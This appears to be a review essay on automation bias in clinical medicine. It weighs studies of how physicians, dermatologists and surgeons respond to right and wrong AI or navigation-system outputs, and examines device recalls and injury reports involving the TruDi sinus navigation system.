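The dermatologists gave up 82 right answers after wrong advice and corrected 139 wrong ones after right advice. Their accuracy rose by one percentage point, to about 65%. If they had always copied the AI, they would have been right 79% of the time. In the 1,953 cases where only the dermatologist or only the AI was right, the AI was right 71% of the time, yet the dermatologists switched to its answer in only 11% of them. Under-reliance on the AI led to far more wrong answers than over-reliance did.

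The scoring makes the dermatologists look slightly more resistant to advice than they were. An answer about a malignant lesion counted as right only above 60 on the slider, so a dermatologist who moved from 30 to 55 on good advice was still marked wrong. But their average weight of advice was also low, at about 0.1, well below that of the pathologists in Rosbach's study.

The experiment's design encouraged the dermatologists to rely on themselves. They committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they knew that the AI failed one time in five. Dratsch's radiologists, by contrast, had just watched the system get ten mammograms right. Küper and colleagues found that dermatologists who reported more trust in the AI relied on it more, but trust explained only about 6% of the variation in reliance. More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less, but those with five years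 of experience or less gained no more accuracy from it than those with more experience.

Küper's data also show how misleading a study can be without a baseline. After seeing the advice, the dermatologists were right in 70% of cases where the advice was right and 44% where it was wrong, a gap of 27 points before rounding. But 16 of those points were there before anyone saw the advice, because the dermatologists found the five misclassified lesions harder, although the researchers had picked them at random. Differences in case difficulty could also explain part of Dratsch's 60-point gap, but how much is unknown.

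### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

A diagnosis that a language model has argued for in prose takes longer to check than a grade for a skin lesion. Qazi and colleagues studied diagnosis with a language model's help in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, carried out in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that included critical evaluation of model output. Each had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, or vignettes, giving 264 cases in total.

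Both groups of 22 could consult conventional resources and diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. One group received unaltered recommendations. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

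Three physicians who did not know which group a participant belonged to graded the answers. They assessed the possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participants given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% of cases with planted errors.

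These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three vignettes on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the unadjusted difference on the other three would have been about 23 points. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, and untrained physicians might have done even worse, so the result does not show that the course was useless. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a possible remedy with 72 AI-trained physicians.

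Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied to Qazi's first trial that any inaccurate information would have this effect. A physician who reads a mislabelled laboratory result, or a confident but mistaken note from a colleague, may also reach the wrong diagnosis, and nobody would call that automation bias. The objection is a good one, and the trial cannot answer it because no participant worked without the chatbot or received the same errors from a human. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, treats a larger difference in scores as stronger automation bias, which is the assumption that Zwaan and her co-authors dispute.

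An older experiment nearly supplies the missing comparison. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with diagnostic advice, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts had written all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI model called CHEST-AI, and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, Dr. S. Johnson. Both descriptions claimed expert-level performance.

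The label did not significantly affect diagnostic accuracy, but the quality of the advice had a large effect. Radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians performed 38% better. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both pieces of wrong advice and another 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. The scoring was generous, since rejecting wrong advice counted as a correct diagnosis even if the physician's alternative was also wrong.

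Gaube's result supports Zwaan's objection, because it suggests that physicians defer to plausible expert advice in general, including a machine's. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they were no better at resisting it. The experiment had no group without advice, so it cannot show how many of the errors the advice caused. It also varied only the labelled source of the advice, but a chatbot differs from a colleague in other ways, since it is available for every patient and physicians can question it at length.

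A trial could settle the matter by giving three groups of physicians the same cases. One group would receive no advice, another wrong advice from an AI, and the third the same wrong advice from a colleague with an equally good record. Comparing the first two groups would show how much harm the wrong advice does, and comparing the last two would show how much of that harm depends on the advice coming from a machine. To tell automation bias from reasonable trust in a good adviser, the researchers would also need to record whether physicians noticed or looked for evidence against the advice.

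The result would matter mainly for choosing remedies, since a wrong diagnosis harms the patient equally in either case. If physicians defer to any confident expert, warnings about AI in particular will probably achieve little. A faulty model can also repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas a mistaken colleague misleads only the few people who ask her. No experiment on individual physicians would detect this difference.

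### Errors the machine made by itself

When researchers plant errors, they may choose different kinds from those a real system makes. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, avoided this problem by using a working system's own mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family physicians each held 20 spoken consultations with simulated patients played by a language model. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every conversation and produced suggestions. The physician could see them in 140 randomly chosen consultations but not in the other 120.

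The assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 51 of the 140 assisted consultations, and the physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of those (56.9%). In the 120 unassisted consultations, physicians did not see the suggestion. It was wrong in 47 of them, and the physician's first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of those (40.4%).

The second figure is more instructive because it shows that physicians and language models find some of the same cases misleading, and often make the same mistake independently. Counting only how often physicians agreed with wrong suggestions would have attributed to the assistant many errors that physicians would have made anyway. The relevant measure is the difference between the two rates, which was 17.0 percentage points after adjustment (95% interval −2.7 to 36.8) and not statistically significant. The data are compatible with no over-reliance,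 and also with the assistant misleading physicians in a third of the cases it got wrong.

If the assistant was right in all the remaining consultations, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 73 of 89 cases (82%) when the suggestion was visible and 47 of 73 (64%) when it was hidden. Showing a suggestion therefore raised agreement by 16 to 18 percentage points, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. These crude counts from a small study are weak evidence that the physicians benefited because the assistant was right more often than wrong, not because they could tell when to believe it.

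Physicians did benefit from the assistant overall. They could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of assisted consultations and 65% of unassisted ones. The comparison favoured the assistant, because physicians working without it were not allowed to look anything up. The paper lists Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

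Cusacovich and colleagues also report that the assistant raised accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 7.7 on the easiest. This fits the idea that a second opinion helps most when the physician is struggling, but part of the pattern is probably a statistical artefact. The researchers defined a case as hard if unassisted physicians did badly on it. Some of those physicians will have done badly by chance, so the assisted group would look better on the same cases even if the assistant did nothing.

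### Accepting advice despite trusting it less

Gaube's radiologists thought less of AI advice but followed it as often as a colleague's. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a similar split between what people say and what they do. In that study, 59 registered nurses and nine physicians in the United States each judged 21 AI recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it had been correct, and gained or lost ten points.

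Participants rated wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale, after adjustment. They still accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They rejected about 16% of the correct ones, counting a failure to answer in time as a rejection. Participants could therefore distinguish correct recommendations from wrong ones to some degree, in both their ratings and their choices, but their doubts were often not strong enough for them to reject a wrong one.

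This was a pilot study, and its 50% rate should not be applied to doctors. The participants came from a commercial survey panel, and nobody checked their credentials. Most were nurses, whose work includes assessment and triage but not usually choosing between competing diagnoses, as the vignettes required. There was no unaided group, so some participants who accepted a wrong recommendation might have reached the same conclusion on their own. The mismatch between participants' stated scepticism and their acceptance of wrong recommendations is the finding that carries over best. A hospital survey that finds healthy scepticism about an AI system does not show that staff will reject its errors.

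### Trials in which AI support helped

None of these experiments measured what happened to patients. The largest trial that did, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Gommers and colleagues published its final results in January 2026. According to Sánchez, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

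A higher detection rate could be misleading if readers were finding more harmless cancers and overlooking dangerous ones. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which come to light between one screening round and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial established that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The researchers did not measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

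MASAI does not contradict Dratsch or the eye-tracking study. It measured the combined effect of every right and wrong output on a whole screening programme, and that effect was clearly favourable. Some of the women with interval cancers may have had a tumour that the AI missed and that two unaided radiologists would have caught, but the trial cannot identify them because each woman's mammogram was read in only one way. Dratsch's experiment isolates such failures but cannot show how rarely they occur. MASAI is much better evidence than Dratsch's experiment for deciding whether to introduce AI into a screening programme, though it offers little help in deciding how to protect the women whom the AI fails.

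The results for language models are more mixed. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult vignettes using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. Much like Küper's dermatologists, the physicians gained almost nothing from access to a model that outscored them.

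In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to close this gap with the same vignettes and a customised version of GPT-4. The physician and the model each analysed the case. The model then produced a summary of where the two analyses agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each proposed diagnosis. Among 70 US physicians, those who saw the AI's analysis before giving their own scored 85% on average. Those who gave their own first scored 82% after seeing the AI's, up from 75% with conventional resources. The difference between the two orders was not significant. The paper reports the AI's own score as 87% in one place and 90% in another, and neither differed significantly from the scores of physicians who used it.

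Everett and colleagues credit the improvement over Goh's trial to the way the system structured the collaboration, since GPT-4 alone performed about equally well in both trials. Their explanation is reasonable, but their trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, and physicians may also have become better at using such tools between the trials.

When physicians answered first, consulting the AI improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The AI's supposedly independent analysis also depended on who answered first. In a sample of 58 cases, it included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI had. A physician who is wrong may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it partly repeats her own answer.

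The AI never worked alone in these studies, so its scores don't show that the physician should step aside. Whoever wrote the vignettes had already decided which symptoms and test results were relevant. In the Spanish simulation, assisted physicians and the assistant did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the assistant's diagnoses depended on questions that a physician had thought to ask. The comparisons show that a model can match or beat a physician at interpreting information once someone has gathered it, but not whether it could gather that information from a frightened or forgetful patient.

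### From planted errors to practice

The experiments differ most in how often the output was wrong and in what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | Participants | Wrong outputs | Origin of the errors | Unaided comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch | 27 radiologists | 12 of 40 | Planted | None |
| Jabbour | 457 hospital clinicians | 3 of 6 from a biased model | Models trained to be biased | Two earlier cases each |
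| Küper | 223 dermatologists | 5 of 24 | Planted | Each participant's first answer |
| Gaube | 265 physicians | 2 of 8 | Planted | None |
| Qazi | 44 physicians | 3 of 6 in one group | Planted | None |
| Choudhury | 59 nurses, 9 physicians | 11 of 21 | Planted | None |
| Cusacovich | 13 family physicians | 98 of 260 | The system's own | Same system, hidden |

Planting errors in the output is the most reliable way to show cause and effect. Apart from chance differences, Qazi's groups differed only in the advice they received, so the advice almost certainly caused the difference in their scores. Together, Qazi's and Jabbour's experiments establish that wrong outputs can lead qualified clinicians into errors they would otherwise have avoided, and that neither a course on AI nor a heat map reliably prevents this.

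These experiments do not show how often this happens in practice, because the experimenters chose the share of wrong outputs, between about a fifth and a half. If Qazi's adjusted difference of 18.3 points in leading diagnoses arose entirely on the flawed vignettes, each piece of wrong advice raised the chance of a wrong diagnosis by about 37 points. That would mean about 18 extra wrong diagnoses per 100 patients if the advice is wrong half the time, but fewer than one if it is wrong one time in 50. At the lower rate, the AI might easily prevent more errors than it causes.

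This calculation assumes that physicians are as easily misled by a system that rarely fails as by one that often does. They may be easier to mislead once a reliable system has made them complacent. A doctor whose system has been right for months has had no warning that it can fail, whereas Choudhury's participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right and had seen it fail 11 times by the end.

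The kind of error matters too. Qazi's team chose errors that a trained doctor should be able to spot. Both that trial and the Spanish simulation used GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and newer models make fewer mistakes that a careful reader would notice. The mistakes that remain are likely to be in cases that are hard for everyone, or to depend on facts the model was not given. When a case is hard for everyone, the physician may have had little chance of being right anyway, so following the machine does the patient less harm. When the model lacks a fact, the physician may be the only person who could have caught the error, for example because she knows that the patient has stopped taking a drug that the record still lists.

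Vignette studies can overstate or understate how often clinicians accept wrong outputs in practice. Participants know that no patient will suffer, so they may check less than they would at work. They also can't examine the patient again, order another test or wait a day, any of which might in a hospital expose a wrong diagnosis before it did harm. On the other hand, they have no other patients to see and know that someone is studying their decisions, so they may be more careful than usual.

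The Spanish simulation's hidden assistant is the best design here for measuring over-reliance on a system's own errors. A hospital could copy it by running software silently for some patients and visibly for others, but the trial would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 17 points would require about 130 wrong suggestions in each group, even without accounting for each physician contributing several cases. At the Spanish assistant's error rate, that would require about 350 consultations per group. If the system were wrong only 5% of the time, it would require about 2,600 per group, and someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis in each consultation to know which suggestions were wrong.

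## Surgeons and machine outputs in the operating room

Before an operation starts, a surgeon can often put off acting on a diagnosis she doubts, as other physicians can. Once it starts, she may act on a machine output within seconds, and often she cannot undo the result. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, note that removing bone is irreversible and that errors of a millimetre can be catastrophic in these specialties.

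A surgeon may have little to check a machine's output against. In keyhole surgery, she sees the patient's anatomy through an endoscope, a thin camera whose flat picture gives no direct sense of depth. The artery or nerve she most needs to avoid may be behind bone she has not yet removed, and visible only on the navigation screen. Unlike a dermatologist, who can look at a mole again if she disagrees with software about it, a surgeon who disagrees with the screen about a hidden artery has only her knowledge of anatomy and the look of the nearby tissue to rely on. She also has to interrupt the operation to think about it.

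### Deciding whether to operate

Surgeons also receive machine outputs well before an operation, when they still have time to think. Risk calculators, for example, use a patient's details to estimate the chance of complications. In *Impact of a Risk Calculator on Risk Perception and Surgical Decision Making*, Sacks, Dawes and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 779 surgeons to read four detailed cases, with or without a calculator's figures. The best treatment was uncertain in every case. The surgeons estimated the risk of serious complications or death from operating and rated how likely they were to recommend an operation on a five-point scale.

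| Case | Calculator's figure | Average estimate without it | Average estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost blood supply to the gut | 25% | 64.6% | 43.7% |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 38% | 53.4% | 47.7% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 14% | 17.5% | 13.6% |
| Appendicitis | 5% | 24.4% | 13.4% |

The weight-of-advice formula roughly measures the calculator's influence if we treat the two groups' averages as one surgeon's first and final estimates. The weights are 0.53 for the lost blood supply, 0.37 for the bleeding and 0.57 for the appendicitis, similar to the 0.44 that Rosbach's pathologists gave their AI. For the bowel obstruction, the final average went slightly past the calculator's figure, but the first average was only 3.5 points from that figure.

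Yet the surgeons' recommendations did not change, averaging 3.7 out of 5 in both groups across the four cases. The calculator's risk figure was lower than the unaided estimate every time, so surgeons who relied on the calculator alone should have recommended surgery more often. They may have thought the alternative to surgery was worse, in which case a surgeon who would operate at a 65% risk would also operate at 44%. The overall average could also hide changes in opposite directions in different cases.

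Sacks and colleagues describe the calculator group's estimates as more accurate, but they measured accuracy against the calculator itself. The cases had no real patient outcomes to compare with the estimates. The trial shows that a calculator can change what surgeons believe about risk without changing what they recommend. No group of surgeons saw a deliberately wrong figure, so the trial leaves open whether they would notice a bad estimate. An unnoticed error would matter even if the recommendation stayed the same, because the surgeon might pass the figure on to a patient deciding whether to have the operation.

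DOTmed's *Understanding the value of a physician's intuition when assessing risk factors* (2023) describes a study of general surgery at one medical centre that compared surgeons' intuition before the operation with a widely used risk calculator. The researchers measured each by its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it ranks a patient who goes on to have a complication above one who does not. Intuition scored 0.70 and the calculator 0.83. Combining the two also gave 0.83, so on average the surgeons' intuition added nothing to the calculator's ranking.

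The comparison was somewhat unfair to the surgeons. They placed patients in broad groups, such as average or higher-than-average risk, whereas the calculator gives a percentage and can separate patients within a group. The comparison also included only patients who had surgery. If surgeons had already turned away people who seemed too frail, it missed some of their most useful intuitive judgments. Still, a surgeon who overrules the calculator on a general feeling about the patient is probably making her prediction worse. She has better grounds for overruling it if she can name something it does not take into account.

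### How navigation finds the instrument

During an operation, surgeons often need to know where the instrument is. Image-guided navigation uses a CT or MRI scan as a three-dimensional map. In the operating theatre, the team registers the scan to the patient, matching points on the scan to the corresponding points on the body. A camera or an electromagnetic device then tracks the instrument and a reference marker fixed to the patient, so that the system can allow for the patient's movements. A screen shows the instrument's tip on the scan.

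In simplified form, the system calculates:

tip's position on the scan = R × (tip's position relative to the marker) + t

Registration produces a rotation, *R*, and a shift, *t*, which together convert positions in the room into positions on the scan. Both are correct only while the marker stays where it was at registration. In the sinus operation described at the start, someone knocked the marker. The system still tracked the marker and the instrument accurately, but it converted their positions with an outdated *R* and *t*, so the screen showed a sharp, steady image of the instrument in the wrong position.

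A twisted marker causes an error that grows with distance from the marker. If the marker turns by two degrees, the system misplaces an instrument tip 10 centimetres away by about 3.5 millimetres, but a tip right beside the marker by almost nothing. A surgeon who tests the system near the marker could find it accurate and then get a wrong position deeper in the head.

Errors can enter at the other stages too. Manzey and colleagues note that the team may load the wrong patient's scan. The system may also have wrong information about the instrument. In September 2023 Acclarent, which sold the TruDi sinus navigation system, told hospitals to stop using certain curettes (scraping instruments) with it until they had installed new software. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), the curette's tip was not where the screen showed it. Possible consequences included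 a leak of the fluid around the brain, impaired vision and damage to the base of the skull.

The surgeon's main defence is to touch the instrument's tip to a landmark she can recognise directly, such as a ridge of bone, and see whether the screen shows it in the same place. One landmark is not enough, because a rotation error may be tiny there and large elsewhere. A smooth surface is also a poor test of sideways errors, since the tip will appear to rest on the bone even if the screen shows it at the wrong point along the surface. Medtronic reminded surgeons to confirm accuracy frequently by touching several bony landmarks, according to an FDA record of another 2023 recall, which concerned a faulty depth display for brain biopsies. The curette recall suggests also running the check with the instrument that will do the cutting, since a different instrument might have passed.

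Even a careful landmark check would miss some faults. According to the FDA, another Medtronic fault could shift the surgeon's plan on the screen and lead her to the wrong place. Touching a landmark tests the position of the tip, but the screen can show the tip correctly and still show the planned target in the wrong place. The FDA's *Medtronic Navigation Inc. Recalls StealthStation S8 Application Version 2.0 and 2.0.1* classifies this recall as the most serious type and reports 2,109 affected devices in the United States. AuntMinnie's *Medtronic recalls StealthStation DBS software* covers a recall of software used in deep brain stimulation, where surgeons place electrodes far inside the brain. It says surgeons should test the registration on several landmarks and also compare the actual position of the inserted tube or electrode with the plan.

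### How often surgeons say they check

*Image-guided navigation* (Manzey, Röttger and colleagues, 2009) reports a survey of 213 German surgeons who used image-guided navigation systems. About four in five said they tested the system repeatedly during longer operations, and 97% said they tested it before a particularly critical step.

Forty-two surgeons, about 20%, reported no further checks after the initial calibration, and seven reported none even before a critical step. Ten doubted that they would quickly notice a malfunction. Fifteen, or 7%, said they would follow the system even when it conflicted with their own assessment.

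Not checking, the behaviour behind the survey's 20% figure, is closer to complacency than to automation bias, although people often cite the figure as a sign of over-reliance. The 7% come nearer to automation bias because they said they would act against evidence they already had. Even so, following the screen may sometimes be right. For example, a surgeon who has lost her bearings among scar tissue may have good reason to trust a system she tested five minutes earlier.

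Both figures could easily be too low. The heads of department chose who received the questionnaire, and 38% of the hospitals replied. More importantly, the surgeons were describing their own behaviour. A surgeon who sees slightly odd tissue, glances at the screen and feels reassured may never experience a conflict between her judgement and the machine's output, so she can sincerely answer that she would trust her own judgement. Choudhury's participants showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did.

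The surgeons still had good reasons to use navigation. They reported less effort and frustration and a better understanding of where they were and what would happen next. They also reported more mental demand and time pressure, so their overall workload was about the same. The time pressure matters for checking because every test takes time from an operation that already feels rushed. Manzey and colleagues concluded that hospitals should make the checks compulsory. That seems right for a test that takes little time and could prevent a stroke or blindness.

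### A drill that stops by itself

Some systems display the drill's position and also stop the drill when its tip reaches the edge of the safe working area, which a surgeon or technician marks on the scan before the operation. In the four-function model, these systems take over part of choosing and acting as well as supplying information.

In 2011 the group behind the German survey published two experiments with such a drill. Participants performed a mastoidectomy, the removal of infected bone behind the ear, on an artificial skull. They had to avoid structures including the facial nerve and the sigmoid sinus, a large vein that carries blood from the brain. Sensors recorded injuries to almost all of these structures.

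The first experiment had 14 participants, all advanced medical students or new graduates, who had never performed the operation on a patient. After two practice sessions, each operated once with the automatic stop and once without it, in varying order.

| Measure | Without automatic stop | With automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operations with an injury | 3 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Average duration | 64 minutes | 100 minutes |
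| Workload rating (0 to 20) | 9.3 | 13.5 |
| Time to respond to a sound | 1,039 ms | 1,151 ms |
| Questions on the skull's anatomy answered correctly | 1.64 of 3 | 1.0 of 3 |

All three injuries were to the sigmoid sinus and would have been severe in a real patient. But three is a small number, and even if the automatic stop made no difference, there would be a one in four chance that three injuries, each made by a different participant, would all fall in the same condition. The way the drill works is a better reason to believe the result, since a drill that stops at the edge of the safe area can hardly injure what lies beyond it, provided that the system locates the edge correctly. An expert who did not know which system a participant had used also judged complications less likely after the assisted operations.

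Much of the extra time and frustration came from stops unrelated to danger. For example, the drill stopped when the camera could no longer track it, and participants had to look up from the microscope to find out why. A better tracking system would remove some of this delay and frustration.

The loss of situation awareness, a person's grasp of her surroundings and what will happen next, was smaller than readers may infer from the table. The researchers interrupted each operation and asked about four things. With the automatic stop, participants judged the distance to nearby structures, recalled completed steps and estimated the time remaining about as well as without it. They did worse only on the specifics of the anatomy, such as the unusual position of the sigmoid sinus in the test skulls. That difference was significant on a one-sided test, which looked only for a loss, but would have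 missed the usual threshold on a two-sided test.

A novice who has not noticed where the vein lies can complete the operation safely as long as the drill stops in the right place. If the drill fails to stop, she is in a worse position than someone who has been watching for the vein all along.

The surgeons in the survey did not think navigation was eroding their own skills, but they expected it to hold back novices who trained with it from the start. In the second experiment, 21 medical students each practised the operation five times, 11 with the automatic stop and 10 without it. All of them then operated without it.

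Both groups improved, and neither injured any of the monitored structures in the final operation. The students who had trained with the automatic stop did not improve significantly less than the others in speed, surgical quality, workload or situation awareness. One explanation is that the automatic stop let them discover where the limits were without injuring anything.

This is weak evidence that such training is harmless. Only three injuries had occurred in the 21 operations before training, so a difference afterwards would have been hard to detect. With about ten students in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of skill. The students could also look directly at the bone they were drilling and compare it with the screen. In keyhole surgery, they would see less and be more tempted to leave the navigation to the machine.

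Experienced surgeons benefited too. In a follow-up, seven of them performed the simulated operation with and without the automatic stop. With it, they achieved better surgical results and had less physical strain, but they took longer and felt they were working harder.

A later experiment with 18 surgeons compared the drill's automatic stop with a less automated system that supplied information about distance but left the surgeon in control. The simpler system gave the same benefits for safety and physical strain, with fewer drawbacks in time, workload and situation awareness. The automatic stop therefore added no safety in this operation, but it might for a tired surgeon or with a much faster instrument, when a warning could come too late for a human to react.

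### When the guidance is wrong

The automatic stop relies on the same registration as the display. If the reference marker has moved by three millimetres, the edge of the safe area moves with it, and the drill may run three millimetres into a structure the surgeon marked for protection. She may also proceed more confidently because she expects the drill to stop.

Very little direct experimental evidence shows what surgeons do when guidance is wrong. The drill experiments included many unnecessary stops, but the researchers did not deliberately misplace the safe area or show a false position. They measured the effects of working navigation and the nuisance of interruptions. The survey included questions about wrong guidance but no observations of it. Estimates from radiology cannot replace the missing evidence, because reading a mammogram with a wrong grade beside it is a very different task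 from steering a drill by a screen.

Research on registration comes closest. Cho and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged whether flat X-ray images were correctly aligned with a three-dimensional scan, a common step in robotic spine surgery. Participants could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify alignment reliably. Work on pelvic images had similar results. These findings cast some doubt on the German surgeons' confidence that they would quickly notice a malfunction, though those surgeons used other systems and could touch landmarks as well as look at images.

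Software cannot yet dependably replace the surgeon's own check of the landmarks. One automated method for verifying such alignments failed in over 6% of cases, even in the narrow application its developers designed it for. Such a check could still be useful alongside the surgeon's own, but it would be dangerous if she treated its approval as a reason to skip the landmarks, because that would itself be automation bias.

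The artificial skull offers a safe way to study this. Experienced surgeons could operate several times with accurate navigation to get used to it, and then once with the display shifted by a few millimetres. The sensors would count the injuries, and observers would record who touched a landmark and who voiced doubts about the screen. Some surgeons would need to operate without navigation as a baseline.

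The setting of such an experiment might also affect its results. In a 2025 study, Cho and colleagues found that people who performed a task in a mock operating room felt that more was at stake and interacted more with the system than people who did the same task elsewhere. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, perhaps because the task was too hard for everyone.

### Overlays and robots

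Newer systems put the machine's output into the surgeon's view. Eydis (2026) reports in *FDA clears Smith+Nephew's AI-powered arthroscopy platform* that in July 2026 the FDA authorised a navigation system for keyhole joint surgery. The system uses AI to build a three-dimensional model from the patient's scans and overlays the model on live video from inside the joint.

An overlay on the surgical video saves the surgeon from looking back and forth between two screens. It may also make some errors easier to spot, since a drawn edge that doesn't line up with a visible edge of bone immediately looks wrong. But surgeons need overlays most where the anatomy is hidden, and overlays are hardest to check there because surgeons have no visible edge to compare them with and the drawing may look as real as the video around it.

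Other software marks where it is safe to cut. In *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed surgeons and other theatre staff about a system that colours safe and unsafe zones during gallbladder removal and is meant to prevent bile duct injuries. One surgeon worried that a "go" zone would give false reassurance and lead them to injure the duct. Another expected a warning to catch the attention of a surgeon who was not concentrating during a routine case.

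Both effects could occur in the same hospital, depending partly on how the overlay handles uncertain predictions. The surgeons interviewed disagreed about this. Some wanted to see the overlay only when the software's confidence was at least 90%, while others wanted an intermediate yellow zone as a signal to slow down. Hiding uncertain predictions makes the picture cleaner, but a surgeon may then make an omission error if she assumes an unmarked area is safe when the software's confidence was just too low to mark it. The interviews recorded what people expect, and nobody measured how they operated.

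Surgical robots raise the same problem. Most current ones leave the surgeon in control, and some keep her instrument within set boundaries. Cho and colleagues point out that these boundaries protect the patient only if the robot's map matches the patient's anatomy. A surgeon often notices a slight misalignment and compensates for it, whereas a robot typically carries out its plan without independently checking the alignment. An undetected error of three millimetres then puts a screw or a cut in the wrong place.

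For now, surgeons usually have to transfer an AI system's suggestion into the robot's commands themselves, so they can catch mistakes if they check. Some experimental robots share the work according to the system's level of confidence. In soft-tissue surgery, one such arrangement safely reduced the operator's working time compared with fully manual control. For drilling into the spine, another form of shared control combined a visual overlay with force feedback and a model of where the surgeon was looking, and it did better than either the human or the robot alone.

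These results are encouraging, but confidence-based control has a weakness. A system calculates its confidence from the information it has, and that information may still look consistent after a marker is knocked out of place. The robot would then be most likely to proceed on its own in a case where the surgeon needed to intervene.

### The TruDi reports

Possible harm to real patients is known mainly from reports about TruDi, the system in the curette recall. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the product. Tuoi Tre News published Reuters' investigation of what followed as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026).

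In the roughly three years before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of a patient injury. In the years afterward, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. At least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports, which the FDA has not confirmed. Most of the injuries allegedly involved the system giving surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. In one case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of a patient's skull, and in another the fluid around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose. Two patients allegedly had strokes after an injury to a major artery.

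On these figures, reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25, roughly nine times as many. The increase deserves investigation, but it does not show that operations became nine times as dangerous, because nobody has published the number of operations in each period. If surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, the number of reports per operation would not have changed. The FDA also warns that its reports may lack detail and that it sometimes receives several about a single incident.

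Reporting habits may have changed as well. When Acclarent wrote to hospitals about the faulty curettes in 2023, it asked them to report any problems with the affected products. Publicity about a fault can lead people to report incidents they would previously have blamed on bad luck or their own mistakes.

Even if the system became more dangerous, AI may not have been the reason. Acclarent described the AI as identifying parts of the patient's anatomy and calculating the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chose. Locating the instrument depends on registration, tracking and calibration, which navigation systems had long before they had AI. The FDA attributed the curette fault to a software design change and did not mention AI.

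Two later recalls also concerned the displayed position. RecallCheck's *FDA Device Recall #Z-2507-2024* (2024) covers 265 suction instruments with incorrect calibration. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) covers 1,198 adapters that, in certain combinations with another part, could make the system less accurate than specified. Faults like these could produce the kind of error that most of the injury reports describe. Adding AI could also do so, because it means changing the product's software, and a change in one part can disturb another. The public records do not show which of these happened in any particular operation.

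The two patients who had strokes have each sued in Texas. Both allege that the AI contributed to their injuries, and one claims that the product was arguably safer before the change. One also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and went ahead despite a warning from the surgeon that problems remained. Reuters could not verify the allegations or establish whether the surgeon gave the warning.

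Acclarent denies the claims and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between TruDi or its AI and any alleged injury. In its view, the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Integra fairly describes what an individual report can establish, but that doesn't explain why the number of reports increased.

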